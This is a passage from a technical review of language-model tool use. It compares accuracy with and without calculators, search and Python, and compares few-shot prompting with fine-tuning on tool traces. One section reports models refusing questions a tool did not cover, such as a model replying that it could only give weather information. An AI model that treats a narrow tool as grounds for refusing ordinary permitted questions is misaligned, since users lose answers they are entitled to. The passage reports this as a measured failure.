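| Limits of the tool | Only limits on its inputs | If stated | Rarely |

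The written description can cover every row, but only if its author thought of each point and got it right. Examples are a useful safeguard because they can show details the author never thought to explain, such as the "#" in an order number.

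## When does access to a tool help, and when does it make answers worse?

Good examples and a clear description of a tool make a model more likely to call it correctly. But even a correct call doesn't improve the answer if the model would have been right without it, and each step of the call is another chance for error.

### The break-even point

Suppose a model calls a tool on every question. It writes the right arguments with probability *g*. If it does, the tool returns the right output with probability *r*, and the model then uses that output correctly with probability *u*. All three steps succeed with probability *gru*. If a step fails, the model may still reach the right answer, with probability *p*. Its accuracy with the tool is therefore

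*gru* + (1 − *gru*)*p*

The tool helps only if this is higher than the model's accuracy without it.

As a made-up example, if *g* = 0.8, *r* = 0.95, *u* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1, then *gru* is 0.684 and accuracy with the tool is about 0.72. The tool would help a model that scores 0.60 alone and harm one that scores 0.80. It would also harm a model that scores 0.95 alone unless *gru* were at least 0.944, which means getting each of the three steps right about 98% of the time.

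A tool can lower the score only because *p* may be low. If a failed call did not make the model's answers worse, *p* would equal the model's accuracy without the tool, and the tool could never lower the score. The repair methods of 2023 came closer to this because they often kept the model's original answer. In the example, raising *p* to 0.5 lifts accuracy to 0.84, which is high enough for the tool to help the stronger model too.

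The formula leaves out cost. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) include it by requiring the gain in accuracy from a tool call to exceed the call's extra cost divided by the value of a correct answer. If a correct answer is worth ten cents and a search costs one cent, the search has to raise the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points.

### Easy questions and hard questions

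Zeng and colleagues tested whether access to tools makes models worse at easy questions. Each model first answered the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K eight times without tools. Questions it got right at least half the time counted as simple, and the rest as complex. The model then answered every question eight more times with a Python interpreter, which it could use or ignore.

Six models that the researchers ran through online services, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 93.2% accuracy on simple questions without the tool and 86.4% with it. On complex questions, the tool raised their average accuracy from 16.4% to 46.0%.

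Sorting the questions this way exaggerates both effects, because of regression to the mean. If a model has exactly a 50% chance of getting each question right, then in eight attempts at each it will do well on some and badly on others by luck. The questions sorted into the simple group will average 61%, and those in the complex group 31%. If the model tried them all again, still without a tool, both groups would return to about 50%. The simple group would seem to have lost 11 points and the complex group to have gained 19.

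Combining the two groups removes the problem. Weighting each group's score by its size gives the following accuracy on all the questions, in per cent:

| Model | Simple questions | No tool | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1,260 | 95.3 | 91.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,276 | 96.3 | 91.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | 1,205 | 89.2 | 87.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,137 | 85.5 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1,123 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
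| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 360 | 36.4 | 69.7 |

In this test, five of the six models did worse overall with the tool, by about 2 to 10 points. For some models, the overall drop was smaller than the drop on simple questions. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, lost 11.5 points on simple questions but only 2.2 overall.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the exception, but its score without tools is suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 96% on the same questions. Something other than mathematical ability, such as the format of its answers, probably lowered Claude's baseline. If so, much of its 33-point gain didn't come from using Python.

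The complex group is also very small for the strongest models. It contains 59 questions for GPT-5.2 and 43 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

Zeng and colleagues ran a second test that largely avoids the sorting problem. They had models answer each question 1,024 times without tools, which leaves little room for luck, and compared the results with eight attempts using Python. The questions came from GSM8K and from AIME, a much harder mathematics competition. For Qwen3-8B, Python helped most on questions the model got right 20% to 40% of the time without tools, and it did harm above a measured break-even point of about 80%.

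The break-even point differed for other models, and was about 70% for the 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5. The 7-billion-weight version and two small Llama models did worse with Python at every level of difficulty, so their calls were too unreliable to help even where the models had the most room to improve.

The models didn't reserve tool calls for the questions that needed them. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on questions it almost always got right without tools, and often made none on questions it almost always got wrong. The six online models averaged 0.53 calls on simple questions and 0.58 on complex ones. The rewards used in training can make this tool overuse worse.

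### When even the right answer doesn't help

In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used newer models to repeat the 2023 comparison between chain of thought and a calculator. On 500 GSM8K questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% with chain of thought and 75.4% with a calculator. OpenAI had trained this model to make tool calls, so a lack of such training can't explain the lower score with the calculator.

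To find the source of the loss, they added one part of the tool at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the original questions and four altered versions, most of which added distracting text.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Tool-call format, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
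| Working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calculator that returns the correct final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

Zhang and colleagues call the drop from the second row to the third the overhead of the calling protocol, and the rise from the third to the fourth the gain from the tool. For GPT-4.1-mini, the overhead is 38 points and the gain is 28. Both figures are inflated because the broken calculator itself lowers the score, as did the disabled tools in some earlier baselines. In the sounder comparison, between the first and fourth rows, the calculator lowered every model's score.

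In the last row, the software returned the correct final answer regardless of what the model asked the calculator to compute, so *g* and *r* no longer mattered. The two Qwen models did slightly better than with chain of thought. GPT-4.1-mini still scored 8.5 points lower, so it must sometimes have failed to use the correct answer or not called the calculator at all.

About 70% of the questions GPT-4.1-mini got wrong with the working calculator were ones it had got right by reasoning alone. On HotpotQA, where the models searched for facts, the tools lowered scores by much less, between 0.6 and 2.5 points.

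### A tool that the model never calls

Access to a tool may make answers worse even when the model doesn't call it. On simple GSM8K questions, GPT-5.2 lost 4.3 points with tool access, though it made only 0.10 calls per question. The calls alone are unlikely to explain that loss, because more than 40% of the answers with a call would have had to turn from right to wrong.

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how access to a tool affects models' answers to questions that don't need it. They wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each subject with its own tool. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as "What is the current weather in Paris?" The other was on the same subject but didn't need it, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Six models answered the second kind of question with and without the tool available.

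Without the tool, they got 98.2% right. With it, they got 63.5% right. The table shows the results by model, in per cent.

| Model | No tool | Tool available | Answers with a call | After an earlier call | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 39.0 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6 | 59.4 | 19.4 | 56.0 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 65.6 | 26.0 | 63.2 | 93.4 |
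| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8 | 94.6 | 2.4 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6 | 100.0 | 16.0 | 99.2 | 97.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8 | 38.0 | 76.0 | 65.2 | 83.6 |

(The third column of figures refers to the plain "tool available" condition. The last column does too, except that the prompt also contains the instruction described below.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's score fell to 23.4% when it had access to a tool, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of its answers. If the tool had done harm only when called, the score would have stayed above 91% even if all of those answers had been wrong. In one case, the model could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tool. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information.

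Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. But Llama 3.3 70B called the tool in three quarters of its answers, so unnecessary calls probably explain more of its loss. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were hardly affected, so having a tool doesn't inevitably cause the problem.

The break-even formula therefore needs another term. If a model calls the tool on a share *c* of questions, its overall accuracy is

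*c* × (accuracy when it calls) + (1 − *c*) × (accuracy when it doesn't call)

The second accuracy may be far lower than the model's accuracy with no tool in the prompt.

Putting a successful tool call earlier in the conversation had mixed effects. Of the 1,056 answers that had become wrong when the tool was made available, 410 were right again, but 232 answers that had stayed right were now wrong. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are due to chance, but the fall from 98.2% to 63.5% is far too large for chance to explain.

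A short instruction raised average accuracy from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the lost accuracy. It states that tools are optional, that they don't limit the model's general knowledge, and that the model should answer directly if the tool doesn't suit the question.

The instruction made some models less accurate on questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B used the tool on 72.4% of these questions, down from 94.4%, and its accuracy fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%.

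### Which tasks gain

Tools can still help a great deal when they supply what a model lacks. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared eight systems with and without search and Python on six sets of questions. The table shows the average change in accuracy when the tools were available.

| Question set | What it tests | Change in points | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Single obscure facts | +25.9 | 0.96 |
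| HotpotQA | Combining several facts | +4.1 | 1.00 |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | −0.6 | 0.64 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | −2.4 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | −3.3 | 0.62 |
| SQuAD v2 | Questions that may have no answer | −7.4 | 0.44 |

SimpleQA is close to ideal for testing the benefit of a search engine, because models rarely know the answer and one good search result is enough to supply it. With search, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 5.8% to 45.0%, and GPT-4o's from 42.4% to 73.2%. HotpotQA requires the model to find several facts and combine them, so more steps can go wrong.

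Python can help with a mathematics problem only if the model first turns the problem into a correct program, and a model that can do this may well be able to solve the problem without Python. Some questions in SQuAD v2 have no answer, and Li and colleagues suggest that extra search results make these questions harder to recognise.

One system, SearchR1, has a large effect on these averages. It was trained specifically to search, and it lost 32.6 points on SQuAD v2 and 14.2 on GSM8K. Without it, the average losses shrink to 3.8 and 1.8 points, while the average gain on SimpleQA remains large, at 20.6 points.

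Li and colleagues chose hard questions by running Qwen3-4B without tools and, for most of the sets, keeping the 500 questions on which it did worst. This could have caused the same sorting problem as in Zeng and colleagues' test, but they measured the no-tool scores again afterwards. On the selected GSM8K questions, Qwen3-4B scored 55% during selection and 90% the second time, though different settings and scoring may explain part of that jump. The model scored 87% with tools, so using the first score as the baseline would have made Python look very helpful, even though 87% is slightly below the second no-tool score.

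Models could also write longer answers with tools, up to 4,096 tokens compared with 2,048 without them. This should have favoured tools, especially in mathematics, which makes the lack of a gain there more convincing.

GPT-5.4 also did worse when offered tools, though it rarely used them. It made about one tool call per hundred questions, but its scores fell by 3.7 points on average and by 9.2 on HotpotQA. That is too few calls to explain the drop, so unless the drop is partly chance, the prompt that offered the tools must have changed how the model answered.

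### Tools that return random results

Bellam (2026), in *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?*, used a placebo to separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of the information it returns. Bellam gave nine open models 500 real software problems and asked them to find the functions that needed changing. All the models could list files, read them and search for exact text. Some runs added two kinds of tool, one that found code by meaning and one that showed how parts of the program were connected.

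In the placebo runs, the extra tools had the same names and output format but returned random pieces of the same program. Bellam fixed the hypotheses and statistical tests before running the models, which rules out choosing the analysis that made the results look best.

The score is the share of tasks in which a model's first ten suggestions included every function that the real solution had changed.

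| Model | Basic tools | With extra tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.013 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.089 | 0.166 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.157 | 0.225 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.282 | 0.354 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.289 | 0.314 |

The extra tools nearly doubled the score of the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest model gained so little that it narrowly failed the test Bellam had set in advance.

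The placebo made no detectable difference to most models, so the real tools helped because of what they returned. But it lowered the scores of two small models, Qwen3-1.7B by 0.020 and Google's Gemma 4 E2B by 0.044. Merely having more tools was much less harmful here than in Paturi and colleagues' test, possibly because the extra tools suited the task and the models were already using other tools.

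The gains shrink because the larger model needs less help. With the basic tools, Qwen3-32B came across all the right code in 63% of its attempts, compared with 27% for Qwen3-1.7B and 37% for Qwen3-4B. It was also better at using what it found. In a follow-up experiment, Bellam inserted the right code into an initial search result and estimated that this produced a correct answer in about 9% of the cases that Qwen3-1.7B would otherwise have missed, 24% for Qwen3-4B and 40% for Qwen3-32B.

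The larger model had a higher *u* in the formula but also a higher baseline, which mattered more. When Bellam made the models search through a plain command line instead, Qwen3-32B found the right code less often without the extra tools, and its gain from them rose to 0.102. So the benefit depends on how well a model does without the tool, and size is only a rough guide to that. The 2023 tests by difficulty found no such pattern for rare names or large numbers.

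Part of the gain for the smallest models came from formatting. They often wrote function names in an invalid form, and the extra tools printed names that they could copy. But all nine models also improved on a simpler score that required only the right files.

### Expensive habits

A tool call can be wasteful even when it doesn't change the answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Su, Huang and colleagues (2026) identified four wasteful patterns and measured each in a model and task where it was common. Their measure of computation includes reprocessing the whole text after each tool output. The last column compares answers with and without each pattern.

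| Pattern | Model and task | Share of answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer it already has | Qwen3-235B, MATH500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Switching between kinds of tool | DeepSeek-V3.1, mixed questions | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Not knowing how the tool works | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
| Writing calls in the wrong format | Tongyi DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100% | Not measured |

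The researchers' prompt for the mixed questions may partly explain the first two patterns. It said that models must check all calculations with Python and that, for complex problems, they should search the web first and then compute. Checking can also be worthwhile if it catches enough mistakes.

The third pattern is clearer. Su and colleagues report that Qwen2.5 models tended to do worse on mathematics once they had Python, and suggest that the models had seen too little of this kind of tool use in training. In one AIME problem, Qwen2.5-7B had to find the largest possible real part of an expression with complex numbers. Its program ended with the line `max_value`, without a command to print it, so the interpreter returned nothing. (Interactive notebooks display such a line automatically, which may be where the model picked up the habit.)

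The model had already made a sign error in its algebra. The program only evaluated the resulting formula, so printing the value would have given about 601 instead of the correct answer, 540.

Tongyi DeepResearch's developers had trained it on a search tool with a particular name and format. When Su and colleagues called the tool `google_search_tool` instead of `search`, among other small changes, the model's accuracy on SimpleQA was 4.8%, while most of the other models scored above 50%.

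Wrong answers generally cost more to produce than correct ones. This may be because a model makes more tool calls when it is already struggling, rather than because the extra calls cause errors. With difficulty controlled for, the correlation between cost and accuracy was only −0.04.

### Choosing when to call

An ideal model would call a tool only when it helps. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how far seven models were from this ideal. In one test, the models described people and things that users had mentioned in real chats. Each model answered first without search, then when required to search, and then when free to choose whether to search. The scores run from 0 to 1.

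| Model | No search | Always search | Own choice | Searches when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% |

Underuse was a problem too. Mistral never searched, although searching would have raised its score by 0.13. GPT-5.5 had little to gain on average.

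Requiring GPT-OSS-120B to search improved 44% of its poor or middling answers and worsened 32% of its good ones. The 32% should be interpreted with caution, because good answers were already in the top group and could only stay there or fall. Overall, search improved 154 answers and worsened 56.

Wu and colleagues also calculated the score from making the better choice on every question about whether to search, which was 0.81 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.94 for GPT-5.5. No model could fully reach this score in practice, because it is calculated by taking the better of the two answers after both are known. It would therefore be higher than the scores with and without search even if search did nothing and the answers differed by chance.

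Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that prompting a model to make fewer tool calls suppressed necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. A method based on a probe of the model's internal activations worked better, cutting calls by 38% while accuracy fell by only 1.7%.

Tests of whether models avoid unnecessary tool calls can also reward models that rarely call tools at all. Zeng and colleagues report that leading models correctly avoided irrelevant tools 80.2% of the time on the Berkeley benchmark. But *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a model that had a perfect record of avoiding unnecessary calls because it made only one call in 238 prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would also have scored well on such a test, even though it failed to answer three quarters of the questions.

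### When there is no other way

These objections matter little when a model can't do the task alone. Without a tool, a model has no access to the current weather in Paris, so its accuracy is close to zero, and even an unreliable tool raises it. The same is true of squaring a 40-digit number, one of the calculator tasks that Wu and colleagues used.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions that a program could answer. In its tests on molecules, accuracy rose and fell with how often the model called the tool. But tools made the comparison with ordinary reasoning more sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

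As with ToolQA, a model can improve on a near-zero baseline and still use tools poorly. On Paturi and colleagues' questions that needed a tool, Llama 3.3 70B made a call every time but answered only 35.0% correctly. When told that tools were optional, it made calls just as often and answered 87.2% correctly.

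## Does fine-tuning on recorded tool use succeed where examples fail?

A prompt has room for only a handful of demonstrations, whereas fine-tuning can use thousands. In the simplest version, supervised fine-tuning on tool traces, developers collect records of tasks solved with a tool and train a model to imitate them. In the few experiments that allow a direct comparison, this usually worked much better than few-shot prompting. It is less clear how well the fine-tuned model can use tools that were not in its training data.

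### What the model imitates

*PRIOR* (2026) describes a tool trace as a series of steps followed by final reasoning and an answer. Each step contains reasoning, a tool call and the tool's output. A trace for the Sydney Opera House question might have two steps, one search for the architect and one for his birthplace.

People can write the traces of tool use for fine-tuning, but this is slow and expensive. A stronger model can write them instead, though the trained model may then reproduce the stronger model's flaws. The model being trained can also write its own traces, and software can filter out the bad ones.

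Fine-tuning makes the tokens in the trace more probable. But the model did not write all of them, because some came from the search engine. Developers therefore usually mask the tool outputs, which means leaving them out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

*L* = −Σ log *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens), summed only over tokens that the model wrote

*Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses this formula to train on 30,395 demonstrations. The tool outputs stay in the text, so the model still learns how to respond to them. Without the mask, training would teach the model to write "Jørn Utzon" as the search engine's reply. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that omitting the mask trains a model on text it had no control over.

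Not everyone agrees that tool outputs should be masked during training, since predicting what a command will print could teach a model how a computer behaves. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) tests this idea on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions, where masking tool outputs removes about 45% of the tokens from the training signal.

### Toolformer: a prompt that produces training data

Toolformer, the 2023 model with five tools, learned from traces that it had largely produced itself. Schick and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model, and a large collection of web pages. They proceeded as follows:

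1. They wrote a few-shot prompt for each tool, showing how to add calls to ordinary text. One demonstration adds the question "Who manufactures Coca-Cola?" to a sentence just before the company's name.
2. GPT-J read the web pages with this prompt. The software found the places where the model was most likely to start a call and had it write several possible calls for each.
3. The software ran all the calls.
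4. It checked whether each result made the next few words of the page easier to predict, and discarded the calls that didn't help enough.
5. The researchers put the remaining calls and results into the original pages and fine-tuned GPT-J on them.

The test in step 4 uses a weighted loss over the tokens that follow the call:

*L*(*z*) = −Σ *w*ⱼ log *p*(*x*ⱼ | *z*, earlier text)

Here *z* is whatever the software places in front of the text, and *x*ⱼ is the *j*th token after the call. The first five tokens have weights of 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15, and later tokens don't count. *L*⁺ is the loss when *z* contains the call and its result. *L*⁻ is the loss when *z* is empty or when it contains the call without a result, whichever is smaller. The software keeps the call if

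*L*⁻ − *L*⁺ ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is a threshold chosen for each tool.

Suppose a page contains the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." The model generates `Calculator(400 / 1400)` before the percentage, and the calculator returns 0.29. If the loss (using made-up numbers) is 2.4 with nothing added, 2.2 with the call alone and 0.9 with the call and its result, the improvement is 2.2 − 0.9 = 1.3. This exceeds a threshold of 1, so the call is kept. Comparing against the call alone matters because the wording of a call can itself make the answer easier to predict.

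In a real case that failed the test, a page reported 85 patients (23%) and then another percentage, 65%. The model generated a call to divide 85 by 23, but the result, 3.70, doesn't help predict 65, and the call scored −0.02. The filter is imperfect, though. For a page with the slogan "Catch this fast train to success!", a search returned an article about a 1971 pop single and still scored 0.92.

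Few-shot prompting has a much easier job here than in the 2023 comparisons, where a badly chosen calculation would have spoiled the answer. Here the software can discard such a calculation, losing only some computation, so the prompt only has to work some of the time. The software can check whether a calculation is useful because the page already contains the words that the result should help predict. A model answering a new question has no such text to check against.

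The method needs a lot of text. Schick and colleagues report that more than a million documents yield only a few thousand useful calculator calls. With a threshold of 1, the method produced 60,974 examples of Wikipedia search but only 994 of the calculator.

### What the calculator added

The table shows accuracy in per cent on three sets of arithmetic word problems. None of the models had demonstrations in the prompt.

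| Model | ASDiv | SVAMP | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on the pages without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 14.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 |

The third and fourth rows are the same trained model, with and without its tools. Allowing tool calls added between 23 and 29 points. Training also helped a little, since Toolformer did better than GPT-J even with tool calls disabled. Schick and colleagues suspect that the model learned some arithmetic from the many unmasked sums and results in its training text.

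The control isn't perfect, because the researchers disabled calls by preventing the model from starting one, which also stopped it from writing out the sum before answering. Some of the gain may come from that extra step. They also didn't compare Toolformer with chain of thought, so the table doesn't show whether it would have passed the stricter test that Jacovi and colleagues applied to few-shot tool use.

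The software also partly determined when the model called a tool. It started a call whenever the opening token was among the ten most likely, not only when it was the most likely. On T-REx, a set of incomplete factual statements, this looser rule raised the share of answers with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%, and accuracy from 47.8% to 53.5%. When a call started only if the opening token was the most likely, the model was fairly selective about using the tool. It got 44.3% right on the statements it completed without a call, compared with 34.9% on all statements when calls were disabled.

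Search helped less than the calculator did. On two sets of factual questions, accuracy rose from 12.6% with calls disabled to 17.7% (Natural Questions) and from 46.7% to 48.8% (TriviaQA). Toolformer could make only one call per question, and its training data had no examples in which one call used the result of another. It therefore could not have searched for the Opera House's architect and then for his birthplace.

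### ReAct: the same method, prompted and trained

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. It introduced the format later used in ToolQA, in which the model alternates between writing thoughts and calling tools. The model could open a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase on it or give its final answer.

The ReAct paper first prompted PaLM-540B with six demonstrations for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

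| Prompt | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain of thought, much like the tools in the 2023 tests. The researchers read 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain of thought. One frequent error was repeating the same thoughts and actions.

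"ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" fine-tuned two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion weights, on 3,000 ReAct traces with correct answers. It did the same for the other three methods. On both models, ReAct was the worst of the four methods when prompted but the best after fine-tuning. Fine-tuned on ReAct traces, the 8-billion-weight model beat every prompted method on the 62-billion-weight model, and the 62-billion-weight model beat every prompted method on PaLM-540B.

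There is good evidence that fine-tuning on recorded tool use taught the models to use the tool, and not just what HotpotQA questions are like. Models fine-tuned on chain of thought or bare answers had the same opportunity to learn about the questions, and they did significantly worse. Yao and colleagues argue that these models mostly memorised facts, some of them false, while the models trained on tool use learned how to look facts up. The evidence covers only one set of questions and three simple actions, however, and the researchers did not fine-tune PaLM-540B itself.

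The result also shows that a teacher doesn't have to be very accurate. If prompted ReAct got 27% of the training questions right, collecting 3,000 correct traces would take about 11,000 questions, and the failures could be thrown away. Some faulty traces would still be kept, because a trace can reach the right answer by luck. In a hand-checked sample of 50 correct ReAct answers, 6% contained invented facts or reasoning.

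Prompting did outperform training in one comparison in the same paper. In a simulated online shop, PaLM-540B succeeded on 40.0% of tasks with a single ReAct demonstration, while a system trained on 1,012 human traces succeeded on 29.1%. Training on a thousand traces therefore doesn't guarantee a better system, but the two systems used different models, so the result doesn't show that training was harmful.

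A prompt may also work only when its examples closely match the task. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's success in a text-based household game depended mainly on how similar the example problems were to the new one. Even replacing words in the examples with synonyms could affect performance.

### Learning a catalogue of tools

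Toolformer and ReAct used only a few tools. *Gorilla* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered 1,645 API calls, each of which loads a particular machine-learning model from one of three online libraries. GPT-4 wrote about ten requests for each call, such as a request for help recognising objects in a photograph. The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to answer each request with the right call.

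One version trained on the requests alone, and another trained with the correct documentation in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent for one of the libraries, TensorFlow Hub. In the middle column, a keyword search picked the documentation, often the wrong page.

| Model | No documentation | Found by keyword search | Correct documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
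| GPT-3.5 | 41.8 | 54.2 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 | 18.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 |
| Gorilla, trained without documentation | 83.8 | 34.3 | 82.9 |
| Gorilla, trained with documentation | 0 | 41.9 | 94.2 |

Fine-tuning turned a model that could hardly write API calls into Gorilla, which usually got them right. Without documentation, Gorilla also far outperformed GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 did as well as the best version of Gorilla when given the correct page of documentation. Much of what Gorilla learned was therefore the contents of the API catalogue, which a developer can put in the prompt instead.

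Each version of Gorilla also did worse when it was tested under conditions that differed from its training. The version trained with documentation scored zero without it, and the version trained without documentation lost almost 50 points when the search engine supplied a page of documentation, presumably because it had never learned to ignore a wrong page.

These results don't measure transfer to new tools. Patil and colleagues split pairs of requests and calls between training and testing, so a test request could need a call that the model had already seen in training with a different request. They do give an example of Gorilla adapting to altered documentation. When they replaced `fcn_resnet50` with `fcn_resnet101` in the documentation, the model used the new name, but they report no success rate for such changes.

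### Tools that were not in the training data

In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested new tools directly. They gathered 16,464 APIs from a commercial marketplace, covering subjects such as sport, finance and weather. ChatGPT wrote requests that needed these APIs and then tried to fulfil them with real calls. If one approach failed, it could go back and try another. The researchers kept 126,486 successful solutions and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-2 7B, producing a model called ToolLLaMA.

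The table shows the percentage of single-tool requests that each model completed. All the models had the documentation and could backtrack from a dead end.

| Model | New requests, familiar tools | New tools, familiar categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 43.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 |
| ChatGPT | 54.5 | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4 | 60.0 | 71.5 | 67.0 |
| ToolLLaMA | 57.0 | 61.0 | 62.0 |

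ToolLLaMA did no worse with new tools than with familiar ones, and about as well as ChatGPT, whose recorded tool use it was trained on. Two other models built on LLaMA and trained for conversation completed no requests. Much of ToolLLaMA's success depended on being able to try another approach. Without that option, it completed only 25.0%, 29.0% and 33.0% of the requests in three test sets.

The test was easier than real use in several ways. The researchers gave each model the right APIs for the request, so it didn't have to find them among thousands. Results were about as good when a separate search program recommended five APIs instead. ChatGPT judged whether a model had completed each request, and agreed with human judges 87.1% of the time. A model could pass without fulfilling the request if it had tried all the APIs and none had returned anything useful. ChatGPT had also written the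 test requests in the same way as the training requests, so their style was familiar even when the tools were new.

Qin and colleagues also tested ToolLLaMA on Gorilla's three libraries, which it had never seen. Given the correct documentation, it got between 85.9% and 88.8% of the calls right, compared with 89.3% to 94.2% for the version of Gorilla trained with documentation. ToolLLaMA transferred well, but GPT-3.5 had reached 95.0% on one of these libraries without any training on it. Once a model has the right documentation, it may mostly need to copy the call correctly.

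Later tests were less encouraging. In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) rebuilt ToolLLaMA on a newer model, Llama 3.1-8B, and tested it on other benchmarks. It failed 22.9% of the cases on Seal-Tools and 86.6% on RoTBench. On Berkeley benchmark questions about tools from the same marketplace as ToolLLaMA's training tools, they report a failure rate of 25.7%, but their count, 28 out of 70, would be 40%.

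The most common error on the Berkeley benchmark was copying information from the request into the call without checking the format, such as entering "5 March" when the tool needs "2026-03-05". A model fine-tuned on thousands of traces can learn this shortcut if copying usually works in them. The shortcut produces the same kind of wrong value that is common in other tool calls.

### More traces, or better ones?

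Training on more traces doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Chen and colleagues compared a Llama model trained on one dataset, ToolACE, with another trained on about 100 times as much data from 33 datasets. The larger collection improved performance by only 5%. They also found that adding data could make a model worse. They argue that a model should train on examples suited to its current ability.

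Models can learn different habits from different datasets, because some contain far more tool calls than others. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares training on three public datasets, which average 1.69, 0.79 and 0.34 calls per example. The share of examples with several calls at once ranges from zero to 54.2%.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills that a model already has. The same paper found that changing all the weights consistently gave worse results than LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. The paper suggests that LoRA better preserves the tool skills from earlier training. This problem hardly arose for GPT-J in 2023, because it had no earlier tool training, but it matters for current models.

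### Learning the task or learning the tool

Fine-tuning a model on recorded calculator use also gives it practice with arithmetic problems, so any improvement may come from that practice rather than from learning to use the calculator. One way to check is to train two models on the same task, one with the calculator and one without.

In *TIR-Bench*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, to read text in rotated pictures. In the direct version, the model learned to read the text straight from the rotated picture. In the tool version, it first learned to output the angle of rotation, then received the picture the right way up and learned to read the text from that.

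Li and colleagues trained both versions on sets of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 pictures. The tool version did much better, and it improved as the training set grew, while the direct version showed no such trend. Practice at the task therefore can't explain the gain. They suggest that direct training on rotated text may even have erased some of what the model had learned about upright text.

The tool version had an easier picture to read, as intended, but the model didn't have to decide whether to call the tool or choose between tools, and the only argument was an angle. Every test picture was turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. With only 60 pictures, each one counted for 1.7 percentage points.

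The experiment also doesn't test the same model when it is only prompted to use the tool. On the same test, GPT-4.1 scored 11.7% by itself and 63.3% in a system that let it write and run Python to edit the pictures. GPT-4.1 wasn't fine-tuned on this task, so a large gain from a tool doesn't prove that fine-tuning was necessary.

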